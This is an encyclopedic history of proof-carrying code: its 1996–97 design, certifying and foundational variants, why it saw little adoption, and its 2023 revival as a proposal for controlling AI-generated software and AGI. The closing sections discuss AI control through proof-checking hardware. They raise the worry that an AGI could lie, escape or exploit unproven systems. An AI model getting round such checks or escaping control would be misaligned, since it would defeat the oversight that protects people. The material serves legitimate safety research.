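# Proof-carrying code and its revival as a safety tool for AI-generated software

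## 1996–97: how proof-carrying code works

Proof-carrying code is a method for safely running a program from an untrusted source. The program comes with a formal proof that it obeys a set of safety rules. The proof is a chain of small logical steps, and the receiving computer checks each one and runs the program only if all of them are valid. George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, published the method in 1996 and 1997, with operating systems and code sent over networks in mind. In the 2020s, several people concerned with AI safety, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, proposed using it on programs that AI systems write.

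The method involves two parties. The *code producer*, which may be a person, a compiler or an AI, supplies the program and its proof. The *host*, which Necula and Lee call the code consumer, is the system that receives the program, sets the rules and checks the proof. The method is appealing because nobody has to trust the producer. A proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, just as a completed sudoku grid is right or wrong whoever filled it in.

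### Other people's code in the kernel

The original problem concerned the kernel, the core of an operating system, which can read and write all of the machine's memory. Ordinary applications run outside the kernel, and switching between the two takes time. By the mid-1990s some operating systems let an application install its own code inside the kernel. Seltzer, Endo and colleagues (1996), in *Dealing With Disaster*, described how this gave applications flexibility and speed but allowed buggy or malicious code to damage the kernel.

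Packet filters show why anyone would accept such a risk. A program that monitors a network usually needs only a small fraction of the packets that arrive. If the kernel passes every packet to the program, the machine spends much of its time switching between the two. A short routine inside the kernel can instead check each packet and discard the ones the program doesn't need. That routine has to be fast, and it comes from an untrusted application.

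Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, identified a weakness in each of the existing protections. A digital signature shows where a program came from but not what it does, so a trusted person can still sign an unsafe program. Run-time checks constrain behaviour but slow every execution. The BSD Packet Filter, then the standard tool, interpreted filters written in a small special-purpose language and checked each memory access at run time. Software fault isolation was faster because it inserts checks before memory operations directly in the machine code, but it protects only memory and cannot enforce subtler properties. Safe languages such as Modula-3 rule out many errors in advance, but the host must accept a single language and trust its compiler, and the language's types cannot express some useful facts. For instance, programmers could not tell the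 Modula-3 compiler that every Ethernet packet is at least 64 bytes long, so it left in bounds checks that this fact makes unnecessary.

### From policy to proof

Necula and Lee's alternative won the Best Paper Award at that year's symposium on operating systems design. Before any program exists, the host's designer publishes a *safety policy*, a formal statement of what a program may do and what it may assume when the host calls it. A safety policy is one kind of *specification*, a formal statement of what a program must do or must never do. The policy consists of a procedure, a set of axioms and a precondition.

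The procedure, called the *verification-condition generator*, turns a program into a logical formula whose truth implies that the program obeys the policy. The axioms are the rules that a proof may use, in this case ordinary first-order logic plus some facts about 64-bit arithmetic. The precondition is what the host guarantees about registers and memory when it starts the program. A policy can also include a postcondition, which must hold when the program finishes.

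Necula and Lee defined "safe" by describing an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha, the processor they used. Before each read or write of memory, the imaginary machine checks whether the policy allows the access. If the policy forbids it, the machine has no next step and halts. A program is safe if it never gets stuck in this way. The real Alpha performs no such checks, but a proof that they would all succeed makes them unnecessary, so the program avoids the time they would take.

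The producer runs the generator on the program to obtain the formula, called the *safety predicate*. It then has to prove the predicate from the axioms, which is the hard part. The finished file contains the machine code and an encoding of the proof. The host runs the generator again on the code it received, rather than relying on the producer's copy of the predicate. It then passes its own predicate and the enclosed proof to a *proof checker*, a program that tests whether each step of a given proof follows the rules, without searching for a proof. If the check succeeds, the host can run the code as often as it likes with no further checking. In a later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula describes the proof as an "explanation" that the producer attaches. The host has to confirm that the explanation follows the agreed rules, concerns the right policy, and matches the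 code.

For the checker, Necula and Lee used the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a small formal language for describing logics, in which a formula corresponds to a type and a proof to an expression. The rule for "and", for example, becomes an operation that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and yields an expression of the type "proof of P and Q". The host can therefore check a proof the way a compiler checks that a program does not add a number to a word. This works only if every expression of the right type encodes a real proof. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) proved this for the part of the framework the method needs by showing that valid proofs and well-typed expressions in a standard form match one to one. The type-checker took up about five pages of C, and Necula and Lee remarked that programmers who distrusted it could easily write their own.

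Another theorem connects the safety predicate to what the program does. If the predicate has a proof and the host starts the program in a state satisfying the precondition, then at every point the program reaches on the imaginary machine, either it has arrived at its final instruction with the postcondition true or it can take another step. It never gets stuck, so it never attempts a forbidden access. The theorem does not guarantee that the program finishes, and it holds only if the generator, the axioms and the checker are correct. These are part of the *trusted computing base*, which later researchers worked hard to shrink.

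### A seven-instruction example

Necula and Lee illustrated this with a small program. In their example, a kernel keeps a table with an entry for each process. Each entry has two neighbouring 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may install code that works on its own entry. The code may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag is non-zero. The kernel starts the code with the tag's address in register r0, so the data word is 8 bytes after that address.

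In the notation of the paper, rd(a) means that the program may read the word at address a, and wr(a) that it may also write there. The expression sel(rm, a) stands for the contents of address a in the current memory. The signs ⊕ and ⊖ are addition and subtraction that wrap around at 2^64, as they do on the Alpha, while ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". The precondition is then:

r0 mod 2^64 = r0 ∧ rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8))

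This means that r0 holds a proper 64-bit value, the program may read the tag and the data, and it may write the data if the tag is non-zero.

The program adds one to the data word if the tag permits. The last column of the table gives the condition that must hold just before each instruction runs. The generator fills in that column from the bottom up.

| Line | Instruction | Effect | Condition that must hold beforehand |
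|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | put the data word's address in r1 | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)) |
| 2 | LDQ r0, 8(r0) | load the data into r0 | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 3 | LDQ r2, −8(r1) | load the tag into r2 | rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 4 | ADDQ r0, 1, r0 | add one to the data | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
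| 5 | BEQ r2, L1 | skip to L1 if the tag is zero | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 6 | STQ r0, 0(r1) | write the data back | wr(r1) |
| L1 | RET | finish | true |

This policy has no postcondition, so nothing needs to hold before RET and the bottom entry is "true". The store on line 6 is safe only if r1 holds a writable address. Line 5 jumps straight to RET when r2 is zero, in which case no condition applies, and otherwise continues to the store, so the condition before line 5 is "if r2 is non-zero, then r1 is writable". Line 4 changes only r0, which leaves the condition unchanged because r0 does not appear in it. Each load adds the requirement that its address be readable. Line 3 also replaces r2 in the condition with the value it loads into r2, the contents of address r1 ⊖ 8. At line 1, the generator substitutes r0 ⊕ 8 for r1, which completes the top row.

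The safety predicate is the claim that, for every value of r0 and every state of memory, the precondition implies the top row. Proving it takes one step of arithmetic: r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 equals r0. With wrap-around arithmetic, this holds only if r0 is a proper 64-bit value, so the precondition starts by requiring that. After the simplification, every part of the top row is also part of the precondition, which completes the proof. Necula and Lee's system found the proof automatically, and the checker validated it in 1.4 milliseconds.

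Necula and Lee deliberately made the program slightly awkward, but this did not hinder the proof. The program loads and increments the data before testing whether it may write, and it reuses register r0 for a new purpose halfway through, because such tricks keep an Alpha processor busy.

Without line 5, the program always writes. The condition before the store is still wr(r1), but no branch now limits it to entries with a non-zero tag. Carried back to the start of the program, the last part of the condition becomes wr(r0 ⊕ 8), which the precondition guarantees only when the tag is non-zero. For an entry with a zero tag, the precondition can be true and the new condition false, so no proof exists. A saboteur who removes the branch but keeps the old proof also fails, because the host computes a new predicate from the altered code and the old proof proves a different one.

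Altering the proof produces either an invalid proof or a valid proof of the wrong formula, and the checker rejects both. If someone alters the code and the check still succeeds, the altered program also satisfies the policy, and in that sense the tampering is harmless.

The proof guarantees only what the safety policy covers. If line 4 added 2 instead of 1, the safety predicate would not change, because the condition there does not mention r0, and the original proof would still pass. The program would be safe but compute the wrong number. A host that needs the right number has to specify it in the policy. The framework allows richer rules. Necula and Lee sketch a version of the example in which the tag is a lock that the code must acquire before writing and release before it returns.

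### The packet-filter experiment

To test whether the approach was worthwhile, the pair wrote four packet filters by hand in Alpha assembly language. The safety policy followed that of the BSD Packet Filter. A filter could read the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and branch only forwards, and it could not change certain registers. A program that only branches forwards must terminate, so the policy covered termination as well as memory. Termination mattered because, as Seltzer and colleagues pointed out, the usual kernel protections did nothing about code that hoards resources.

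| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Size of code and proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code they came with. Necula and Lee ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon, alongside equivalent filters built in other ways. Theirs ran about 10 times faster than the BSD Packet Filter and about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation. Necula reports that they were twice as fast as the Modula-3 filters.

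The tenfold figure is the least surprising of these, because it compares hand-tuned machine code with an interpreter, and much of the gap would exist with or without proofs. Similarly, a compiler produced the Modula-3 filters, while an expert hand-tuned the proof-carrying ones. The comparison with software fault isolation is more informative. The pair inserted run-time checks into their own assembly filters, so the 25% difference comes close to measuring the effect of the checks alone. The comparison was still not perfectly even, because to make fault isolation workable they let those filters read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory, however short the packet, which is a looser rule than the one the proofs established.

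Checking a proof takes time up front, which the host recovers only if the code then runs fast enough for long enough. For Filter 4, the break-even point came after 1,200 packets against the BSD Packet Filter, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so the longest of these waits was roughly half a minute. That is negligible for a filter that stays installed all day, but the older methods would have been quicker for code that runs only once.

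### Finding the proofs

The host's side of the method worked well from the start, but the producer's side was difficult. Necula and Lee acknowledged that automating proof generation was one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

Their theorem prover, "admittedly a toy" in their words, took 5 to 10 seconds to find the proof for a packet filter when it needed no human help. Checking the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. A better prover would have narrowed the gap, but the two tasks differ in kind. Proofs are checked by type-checking in the logical framework, which is decidable, meaning that a fixed procedure always ends with a yes or a no. Proving a formula of first-order logic is undecidable in general, so no procedure can settle every case. Necula considered this division of labour the main contribution of the work. The producer puts in the ingenuity, effort and human help needed to find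 the proof, and does so only once, while the host just runs a mechanical check.

When the toy prover could not complete a proof, someone had to supply the missing fact about arithmetic, which the prover stored for later sessions. Necula conceded that the axioms had been chosen "a bit haphazardly", with additions to the logic as the need arose. This was adequate for an experiment, but Necula wrote that wide use would require every host to adopt the same logic, and that choosing it might be difficult.

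A producer who cannot find a proof can add a run-time check at the point that is hard to prove safe. If the code tests an array index just before using it, proving that the index is in range becomes trivial. Such checks slow the program slightly, but the packet filters never needed them.

Proof size was another worry. At a branch, the generator combines the conditions for both destinations into one formula. If the two paths later rejoin, everything after the meeting point appears in the formula twice, and the doubling repeats with each such branch. In the worst case, the proof grows exponentially with the length of the program. Necula and Lee had not run into this in practice, but they wondered whether that was only because they wrote their programs by hand, and people avoid writing code that is so hard to follow.

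Loops caused the most difficulty. The bottom-up calculation in the example works because control only moves forwards; in a loop it would never end. The standard remedy is a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. The producer has to prove that the invariant is true when the loop begins, that each pass preserves it, and that it is strong enough to establish whatever must hold afterwards. The host can accept invariants from an untrusted producer because a false one makes the safety predicate impossible to prove. Invariants also help keep proofs small, because they divide a program into short sections that can be treated separately.

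Necula and Lee tested their method on a routine that computes the checksum of an internet packet's header. The routine had 39 instructions, including a loop of 8, and ran twice as fast as the C version in the kernel they were using. The whole file was 1,610 bytes, and the proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. Their system could not find the loop invariants, so they wrote them by hand. They called finding invariants automatically for assembly programs in general the most important problem left to solve.

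The 1997 paper contains an example in which invariants take almost no effort to produce. Standard ML is a programming language whose type system guarantees that well-typed programs never misuse memory, and this guarantee inspired proof-carrying code. It no longer holds once a programmer links in code written in C or assembly language. Necula took a function that adds up a list whose elements are either integers or pairs of integers, wrote it in hand-optimised Alpha assembly, and proved that it respects a particular ML compiler's data layout. In that layout an integer is a single machine word, a pair is the address of two consecutive words, and a list is either zero or the address of a cell. The loop invariant states only that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer. For policies about types, Necula found, simple rules can generate such invariants from the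 types of the registers in use. The result is weaker, however, because the postcondition requires the function to return an integer but does not require that integer to be the sum.

Necula doubted that even this approach, proving properties of finished machine code, would scale to programs of realistic size. He thought it more promising to have the compiler produce the proof along with the machine code. A compiler has already checked the types of the source program. If it keeps that type information during translation, it can use it to prove that the output is type-safe. In 1997 such a *certifying compiler* existed only for a very small language.

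## 1998–2022: better compilers, smaller checkers and little adoption

In 1997, finding a proof often took human help, and the host had to trust a generator, a set of axioms and a checker that people had verified only on paper, if at all. Researchers made good progress on both problems over the next decade, but few people outside research ever used the results.

### Compilers that produce proofs

Necula and Lee's *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (1998) presented Touchstone, a certifying compiler for a type-safe subset of C. The subset left out unsafe features, such as pointer arithmetic and freeing memory by hand, and stored every array with its length. Touchstone translated a program into optimised Alpha assembly code and passed it to a certifier, which returned either a proof of type safety or a counterexample pointing to a possible violation.

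The certifier reused the generator and checker from the earlier work, but now the compiler supplied the hints they needed. It recorded the types of each function's arguments and result, along with an invariant for each loop. The invariant gave the types of the registers in use and sometimes a simple fact about a number.

One of Necula and Lee's examples adds up an array of n four-byte integers that starts at address a. Each pass through the loop reads the integer at address a + 4i, which is safe if 0 ≤ i and i < n. A conservative compiler would test both conditions on every pass, but Touchstone removed the tests. The loop stops when i reaches n, so i < n at every read. Touchstone also determined that i starts at 0 and only increases, and added i ≥ 0 to the invariant. The prover then only had to show that 0 ≥ 0, that i + 1 ≥ 0 whenever i ≥ 0, and that the two bounds make the read safe.

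The prover could work without human help because the Touchstone compiler removed a bounds test only after establishing that the test would always succeed. The prover therefore needed only to match the compiler's arithmetic reasoning. Where the compiler could not establish that a test would always succeed, it left the test in the program, which made the proof easy.

The compiler provides no such help with richer properties, such as whether a function sorts an array. The types do not express what "sorts" means, so someone must first write a definition. The compiler also never proves that the function sorts while generating machine code, so the prover has no earlier reasoning to repeat. It would have to discover invariants about the array's contents, and no procedure can do that for every program.

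This limit sometimes affected even proofs of memory safety. Two of the eight test programs, a text search and a decompression routine, computed array positions from values stored in other tables. Proving that those positions were in range would have required complicated facts about the whole program, so Touchstone kept the run-time tests. It removed all the run-time tests from three other programs only after Necula and Lee added one-line preconditions by hand.

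On average the proofs were 2.5 times the size of the machine code, and ordinary compression could halve that. Compilation took 72% of the time and proving took 22%, while generating the predicate and checking the proof took about 3% each. The host repeats only the last two steps. The compiled programs ran about 10% faster than the output of the GNU C compiler and about 12% slower than that of DEC's compiler, neither of which checked array bounds. Necula and Lee had favoured programs where removing bounds tests would matter, so these speeds may not hold for C programs in general.

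The certifier was also a good way to find compiler bugs. Necula and Lee recalled only one bug that got past it during development.

### Java, smaller proofs and typed assembly language

Colby, Lee and Necula next applied proof-carrying code to Java, which people already used for downloaded programs. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (2000) described a system from their company, Cedilla Systems. Its compiler, SpecialJ, compiled Java bytecode, the portable form in which Java programs are usually distributed, into machine code for Intel processors. The proof went into an extra section of the file, which existing tools ignored. The compiler handled objects and exceptions but did not yet support threads or loading new classes while a program ran.

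SpecialJ's proofs were 10–40% of the size of the code, and a new encoding reduced this to 5–10% in preliminary results. Touchstone's proofs had been 2.5 times the size of the code. The figures are not directly comparable, because the source language and processor were different, but proof size no longer looked like a serious obstacle.

Much of the saving came from omitting parts of the proof that the checker could reconstruct. A fully written formal proof repeats itself. For example, each use of the rule for "and" restates two formulas that the checker could read off the conclusion. Necula's earlier encoding already omitted some of this material. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) explain in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* how Necula and Shree Rahul went further with *oracle-based checking*. Where a missing piece of the proof has several possible reconstructions, the file gives only the number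 of the right one. Picking one of four candidates takes two bits, however long the missing piece would have been. However, the extra work makes the checker more complicated, and the host has to trust the checker.

Greg Morrisett, David Walker and colleagues took a different approach with *typed assembly language*. Their compiler kept the source program's types through every stage, so the finished assembly code was annotated with the type of value each register should hold at the start of each block. A type-checker could then confirm that the instructions matched these types. Morrisett and colleagues proved on paper, once for the whole language, that well-typed programs are safe, so each program needed only its type annotations, which serve as a very short proof. This was simpler than general proof-carrying code but less flexible. Necula and Lee noted that it still had trouble with programs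 from which an optimiser had removed the array-bounds tests.

These techniques eventually worked on large compilers. *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers* (Condit, Chen and colleagues, 2008) describes adding type preservation to a complex optimising compiler. The compiled code was only 2.3% slower than before, but the compiler itself was 82.8% slower.

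### A false axiom in SpecialJ

Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, was more worried about the host's side. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), he pointed out that a bug in the verification-condition generator, the axioms, the typing rules or the checker would break the guarantee. The checker was small, but the generator in Cedilla's system was 23,000 lines of C. If it generated the wrong formula, the producer would prove that formula and the host would accept the proof.

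The typing rules also worried Appel. Existing systems treated facts about a particular type system as axioms of the logic. Their designers had proved such facts on paper, but often for a simplified version of the system they built.

SpecialJ turned out to have this kind of flaw. *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (League, 2002), the slides for a doctoral defence at Yale, reported a faulty axiom about method calls that had gone unnoticed for more than three years. Each Java object carries a pointer to a table of the methods for its class. To call a method on an object x, the machine code looks up the method in x's table and then runs it with x as its argument. The code must pass x itself, or at least an object of exactly the same class. If it passes an object y of a different class, the method may treat y's fields as something they are not (League, 2003, *Typed compilation of objects*).

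In League's example, objects of one class hold the address of a byte array, and objects of another hold an ordinary integer in the same position. The first class has a method that writes to the array, and the attacker runs it on an object of the second class. The method treats the integer as an address and writes there, so the attacker can choose which part of memory to overwrite by choosing the integer.

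In such an attack, the checker would have worked correctly. The proof would have followed from the axioms, but one of the axioms was false, so a more reliable checker would not have helped.

### Proofs from the machine up

Appel's remedy, *foundational proof-carrying code*, removes both the generator and the built-in typing rules. The host's logic contains only general mathematical logic, some arithmetic, a description of the processor and a definition of safety. The producer must prove everything else, including the typing rules.

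The description treats the state of the machine as a pair (r, m), where r gives the contents of each register and m the contents of each memory address. Each instruction is a relation between the state before and the state after. Loading a word into register i from the address in register j plus a constant c, for example, means that:

r′(i) = m(r(j) + c) ∧ readable(r(j) + c) ∧ (∀x ≠ i. r′(x) = r(x)) ∧ m′ = m

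Here r′ and m′ are the new registers and memory. The formula requires register i to receive the word, the address to be readable, and everything else to stay the same. If the address is not readable, no new state satisfies the formula, so the machine has no next step. This is the same device as Necula and Lee's imaginary Alpha, but it is now part of the logic in which the producer writes the proof. Writing ↦ for one step and ↦* for any number of steps, Appel defines a safe state as follows:

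safe-state(r, m) = ∀r′, m′. (r, m) ↦* (r′, m′) ⇒ ∃r″, m″. (r′, m′) ↦ (r″, m″)

A state is safe if the machine can always take another step, whatever state it reaches from there. A program is safe if it begins in a safe state wherever the host loads it in memory. The program appears in the theorem as a list of numbers, the actual machine instructions, so the host doesn't have to trust an assembler either.

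Proving such a theorem directly for every program would be impractical, so Appel still used types to organise the proofs. He defined each type as a set of values and proved each typing rule as a lemma about those sets. A wrong rule like SpecialJ's could not be proved this way unless the underlying logic were inconsistent.

Appel and colleagues then tried to build the smallest useful checker for Sun's Sparc processor. Its trusted computing base was 2,668 lines long. C code made up 803 of those lines, and the other 1,865 stated the logic and the safety theorem, with most of them describing the Sparc. The C code used no libraries and compiled to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to check for errors introduced by the compiler.

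For comparison, they cited Edward Felten, a computer scientist who had studied the first web browsers to run Java. Felten found an average of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. The last column below applies that rate to each system.

| System | Trusted lines | Bugs at Felten's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Java virtual machines | 50,000–200,000 | 17–67 |
| SpecialJ | 36,000 | 12 |
| Appel and colleagues' checker | 2,668 | about 1 |

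The last column is only a rough illustration. Felten gave Appel his figure in a personal communication, and it came from first-generation software. A Java virtual machine also does much more than check, load and start a program. And a line of C and a line of logic can fail in different ways, as the false axiom showed. Still, the gap between SpecialJ and the small checker is more than tenfold, which is large enough to be meaningful despite these limitations.

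A checker this small required large proofs. Appel and colleagues rejected the encodings that had shrunk SpecialJ's proofs, because decoding them would have required more trusted code. Their test proof, a collection of lemmas for use in later safety proofs, had 4.2 million nodes and took about ten seconds to load and check. They planned to have the producer first send a proof that a typed assembly language was sound, after which each program would need only its types. The extra code for this took 366 lines of C.

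*Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Wu, 2005) described the first complete system of this kind. The system compiled the core of the ML language to Sparc machine code, though its soundness proof was still "nearly complete".

Appel's objection largely prevailed, and Necula moved in a similar direction. In *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators* (2003), Necula and Schneck let the producer supply most of the verifier, so the host had to trust only a small core. In *The Open Verifier Framework for Foundational Verifiers* (2005), Chang, Chlipala, Necula et al. developed this into a system they called an instance of foundational proof-carrying code.

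### Why few people adopted it

In 2007 the programming-languages branch of ACM, the main professional society for computing, named Necula's 1997 paper the most influential from the 1997 POPL conference. According to *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Princeton University's history of Appel's project, the project's methods for modelling types led to later tools for proving programs correct, including Iris and VST. Mainstream operating systems and browsers, however, did not start requiring proofs.

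The reasons for this are partly inferred. The most important was probably that automatic proofs covered little beyond type safety, which Java already offered. Switching to SpecialJ would have given a host more speed and a smaller trusted computing base, but Java virtual machines were becoming faster, and few customers choose software by the size of its trusted computing base. For most of the properties that Java could not guarantee, someone still had to write a specification and help find the proof.

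Compiler writers also had little incentive to adopt proof-carrying code. They would have had to rework their products and accept slower compilation, mainly for the benefit of hosts. Hosts, in turn, could not demand proofs until enough programs came with them. Necula had warned in 1997 that every host would need to adopt the same logic, but the research groups built several incompatible ones.

Foundational systems also took a lot of work to build. Princeton University dates the project from 1999 to 2005 and says five doctoral theses contributed parts of the system. The finished system handled one source language on one processor. A company would have had to repeat much of that work for Intel processors and keep it up to date as its compiler changed.

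### What hosts used instead

Many hosts accepted code based on who supplied it. Wu gives the example of Windows updates, which Microsoft signs and a computer installs after checking the signature. Other hosts confined the code while it ran. Today's browsers do a quick type check on WebAssembly, a low-level portable format, then run each program inside its own region of memory.

Java adopted part of the idea behind proof-carrying code. A Java virtual machine checks the types in bytecode before running it, and originally it had to work out which types held at each point. That took too much memory for small devices. In the late 1990s Eva Rose proposed that the producer send these types with the program, explicitly adapting Necula and Lee's idea. Since Java 6, released in 2006, compilers have recorded the types at the points where different paths through a program meet, and the virtual machine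 only has to confirm them. This is probably the most widely used relative of proof-carrying code, although it guarantees no more than earlier bytecode verification did.

CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute Inria, moved the proof from the program to the compiler. Necula and Lee had built Touchstone partly because nobody in 1998 could prove an optimising compiler correct automatically. Leroy's group proved CompCert correct with a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Their theorem states that the machine code behaves as the source program prescribes. This guarantee is much stronger than type safety, but it helps mainly people who compile their own code. A host that receives machine code from a stranger cannot check whether CompCert produced it, and CompCert would translate a malicious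 program just as faithfully.

Linux took a different approach to the original problem of running other people's code in the kernel. Since 2014 it has let programs install small extensions in a format called eBPF, a descendant of the BSD Packet Filter that Necula and Lee had used for comparison. Before accepting an extension, a verifier in the kernel follows the possible paths through it and tracks the type and range of each value. As in proof-carrying code, most of the checking happens before the extension runs, but the producer supplies no proof, so the kernel has to do the full analysis.

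That arrangement is convenient for producers until the verifier rejects a safe program because its estimate of some value is too loose. Programmers then have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it. More precise analysis would help, but it would add complexity to the kernel, where the verifier's main source file already exceeds 20,000 lines. Bugs in the verifier have let attackers take control of the machine. Since 2022 the kernel's default settings have barred ordinary users from loading eBPF programs, partly because of attacks that exploit speculative execution in processors, so in practice extensions come mostly from users who are already trusted.

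In *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025), Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich brought proofs back to this setting. In their system, when the eBPF verifier is about to reject a program because its estimate of a value's range is too loose, software outside the kernel searches for a proof that the value lies within a narrower range. A small checker inside the kernel tests the proof, and if it is valid, the verifier continues with the narrower range. Necula and Lee divided the work the same way, but here the proof covers only the steps where the existing analysis fails. The change lets the kernel accept more safe programs, but it doesn't shrink the trusted computing base, which still includes the whole verifier and now the new checker as well.

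## 2023–24: the idea becomes a proposal for controlling AI

In July 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on how to regulate AI. The *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) covered the history of AI, its risks and possible rules for companies. Russell also discussed people who might ignore such rules and deliberately run a dangerous system. He thought policing the spread of software was essentially impossible. Advanced chips are easier to control because very few manufacturers can make them and their factories cost tens of billions of dollars.

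Russell therefore suggested building computers that check each program before running it. At first they might only look for a digital signature from an approved supplier. In the long run he preferred that each program carry its own proof of safety, because no authority would then have to decide who may supply software. Today's machines run any program they don't recognise as malicious, whereas Russell's would run only programs they could establish were safe. In a footnote, he named proof-carrying code as an efficient way to do this and noted that it was not yet widely used.

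Necula and Lee's kernel checked programs to protect itself, so its owner had good reason to leave the checker on. Under Russell's proposal, computers would check programs to protect other people, possibly from the computer's owner, who might well want to disable the checker. The checker therefore has to be somewhere the owner cannot easily remove it, such as in the chip.

Russell also told the senators that nobody yet knew how to write a safety criterion that would rule out only the systems that threaten human survival. His proposal therefore still lacked the safety policy that the host needs in the 1996 design for proof-carrying code.

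### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan

That September, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro published a much more detailed plan in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people can. They argued that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AGI, because even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem.

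They define proof-carrying code much as Necula did, and add *provably compliant hardware*, which provably meets its own formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the right key, an aircraft that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI) that runs only proof-carrying code. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Under the plan, the GPUs would not run an uncertified design program, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

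Tegmark and Omohundro divide the production of such code into four tasks.

| Task | Who does it | Their assessment in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the algorithm | AI | Machine learning already beats human programmers at many tasks, but nobody can read the result |
| Write the specification | People, with help from AI | This should stay in human hands |
| Write the code | AI | Hard |
| Prove that the code meets the specification | AI | Hard; people had done it for a small operating-system kernel, with enormous effort |

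AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker", which people must be able to trust. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines. That figure leaves out much of what a host must trust, because Metamath's checker tests proofs in general mathematics and contains no description of a processor. In Appel's small checker, the description of the logic, the processor and the safety theorem was more than twice as long as the C code. A host for AI-written code would need a similar description, and for a drone or a DNA synthesiser it would be far longer and harder to get right.

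Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the AI that people finally deploy would usually be ordinary software rather than a neural network. They consider the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify easily. They think neural networks succeed because training can improve them through many small adjustments to their parameters, whereas a search through possible Python programs can't proceed so gradually. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. An AI might write down what it has learned as code, as a physicist writes down a law of motion, or a second AI might examine the network and extract the algorithm. They concede that the first route may work only once AGI exists, which some researchers think would be too late.

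In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success with the second route. Software examined a neural network that had learned addition, then wrote Python code that did the same job. His team proved that the algorithm was correct for all numbers, including those outside the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. Addition is also an unusually favourable case because people already knew a short algorithm for it, whereas nobody knows whether one exists for translating a novel. In another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the software-testing tool Hypothesis predicted that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. If so, companies will keep deploying neural networks for those tasks, and someone will still have to deal with the risks.

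Necula and Lee's 1996 policies covered memory, registers and termination, while Tegmark and Omohundro want an AGI to prove that it never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons. They expect machine learning to find the proofs, the task whose difficulty most worried Necula and Lee. Machine learning helps less with writing specifications, which is much harder for lying than for memory access. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier specifications, such as a rule that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Enforcement would also differ from the 1996 system, because they want a global standard that compels hardware makers to check the proofs.

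### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that any system without a proof of safety is vulnerable. They rely on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem: if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms. This theorem is different from his more famous incompleteness theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro note that computers have a finite number of states and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may find.

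This is correct for a finite formal model, and the argument doesn't require Gödel's results. If a machine has a finite number of states, a starting state and a complete table of which states can follow which, we can list every state it can reach. If the list contains a forbidden state, the path to that state is an attack. If it doesn't, the list proves that the machine is safe. The table must be complete because, if the axioms describe the machine only partly, a missing proof may just mean that some other machine fitting the same description is unsafe.

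The theorem also sets no limit on the length of the proof. A memory of 300 bits has 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can check that many states one by one, so a usable proof must rely on some pattern that covers many states at once, as a loop invariant does. Some safe machines probably have no short proof of safety, because if they all did, NP and PSPACE, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different, would be the same.

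Similarly, an attack can exist that no attacker is able to find. If a lock has a 128-bit key, the statement "nobody without the key can open the lock" is strictly false and cannot be proved, because an intruder might guess the key. But a single guess has about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of being right. Cryptographers therefore prove weaker statements, which apply only to attackers with limited computing power or put a limit on the chance of success.

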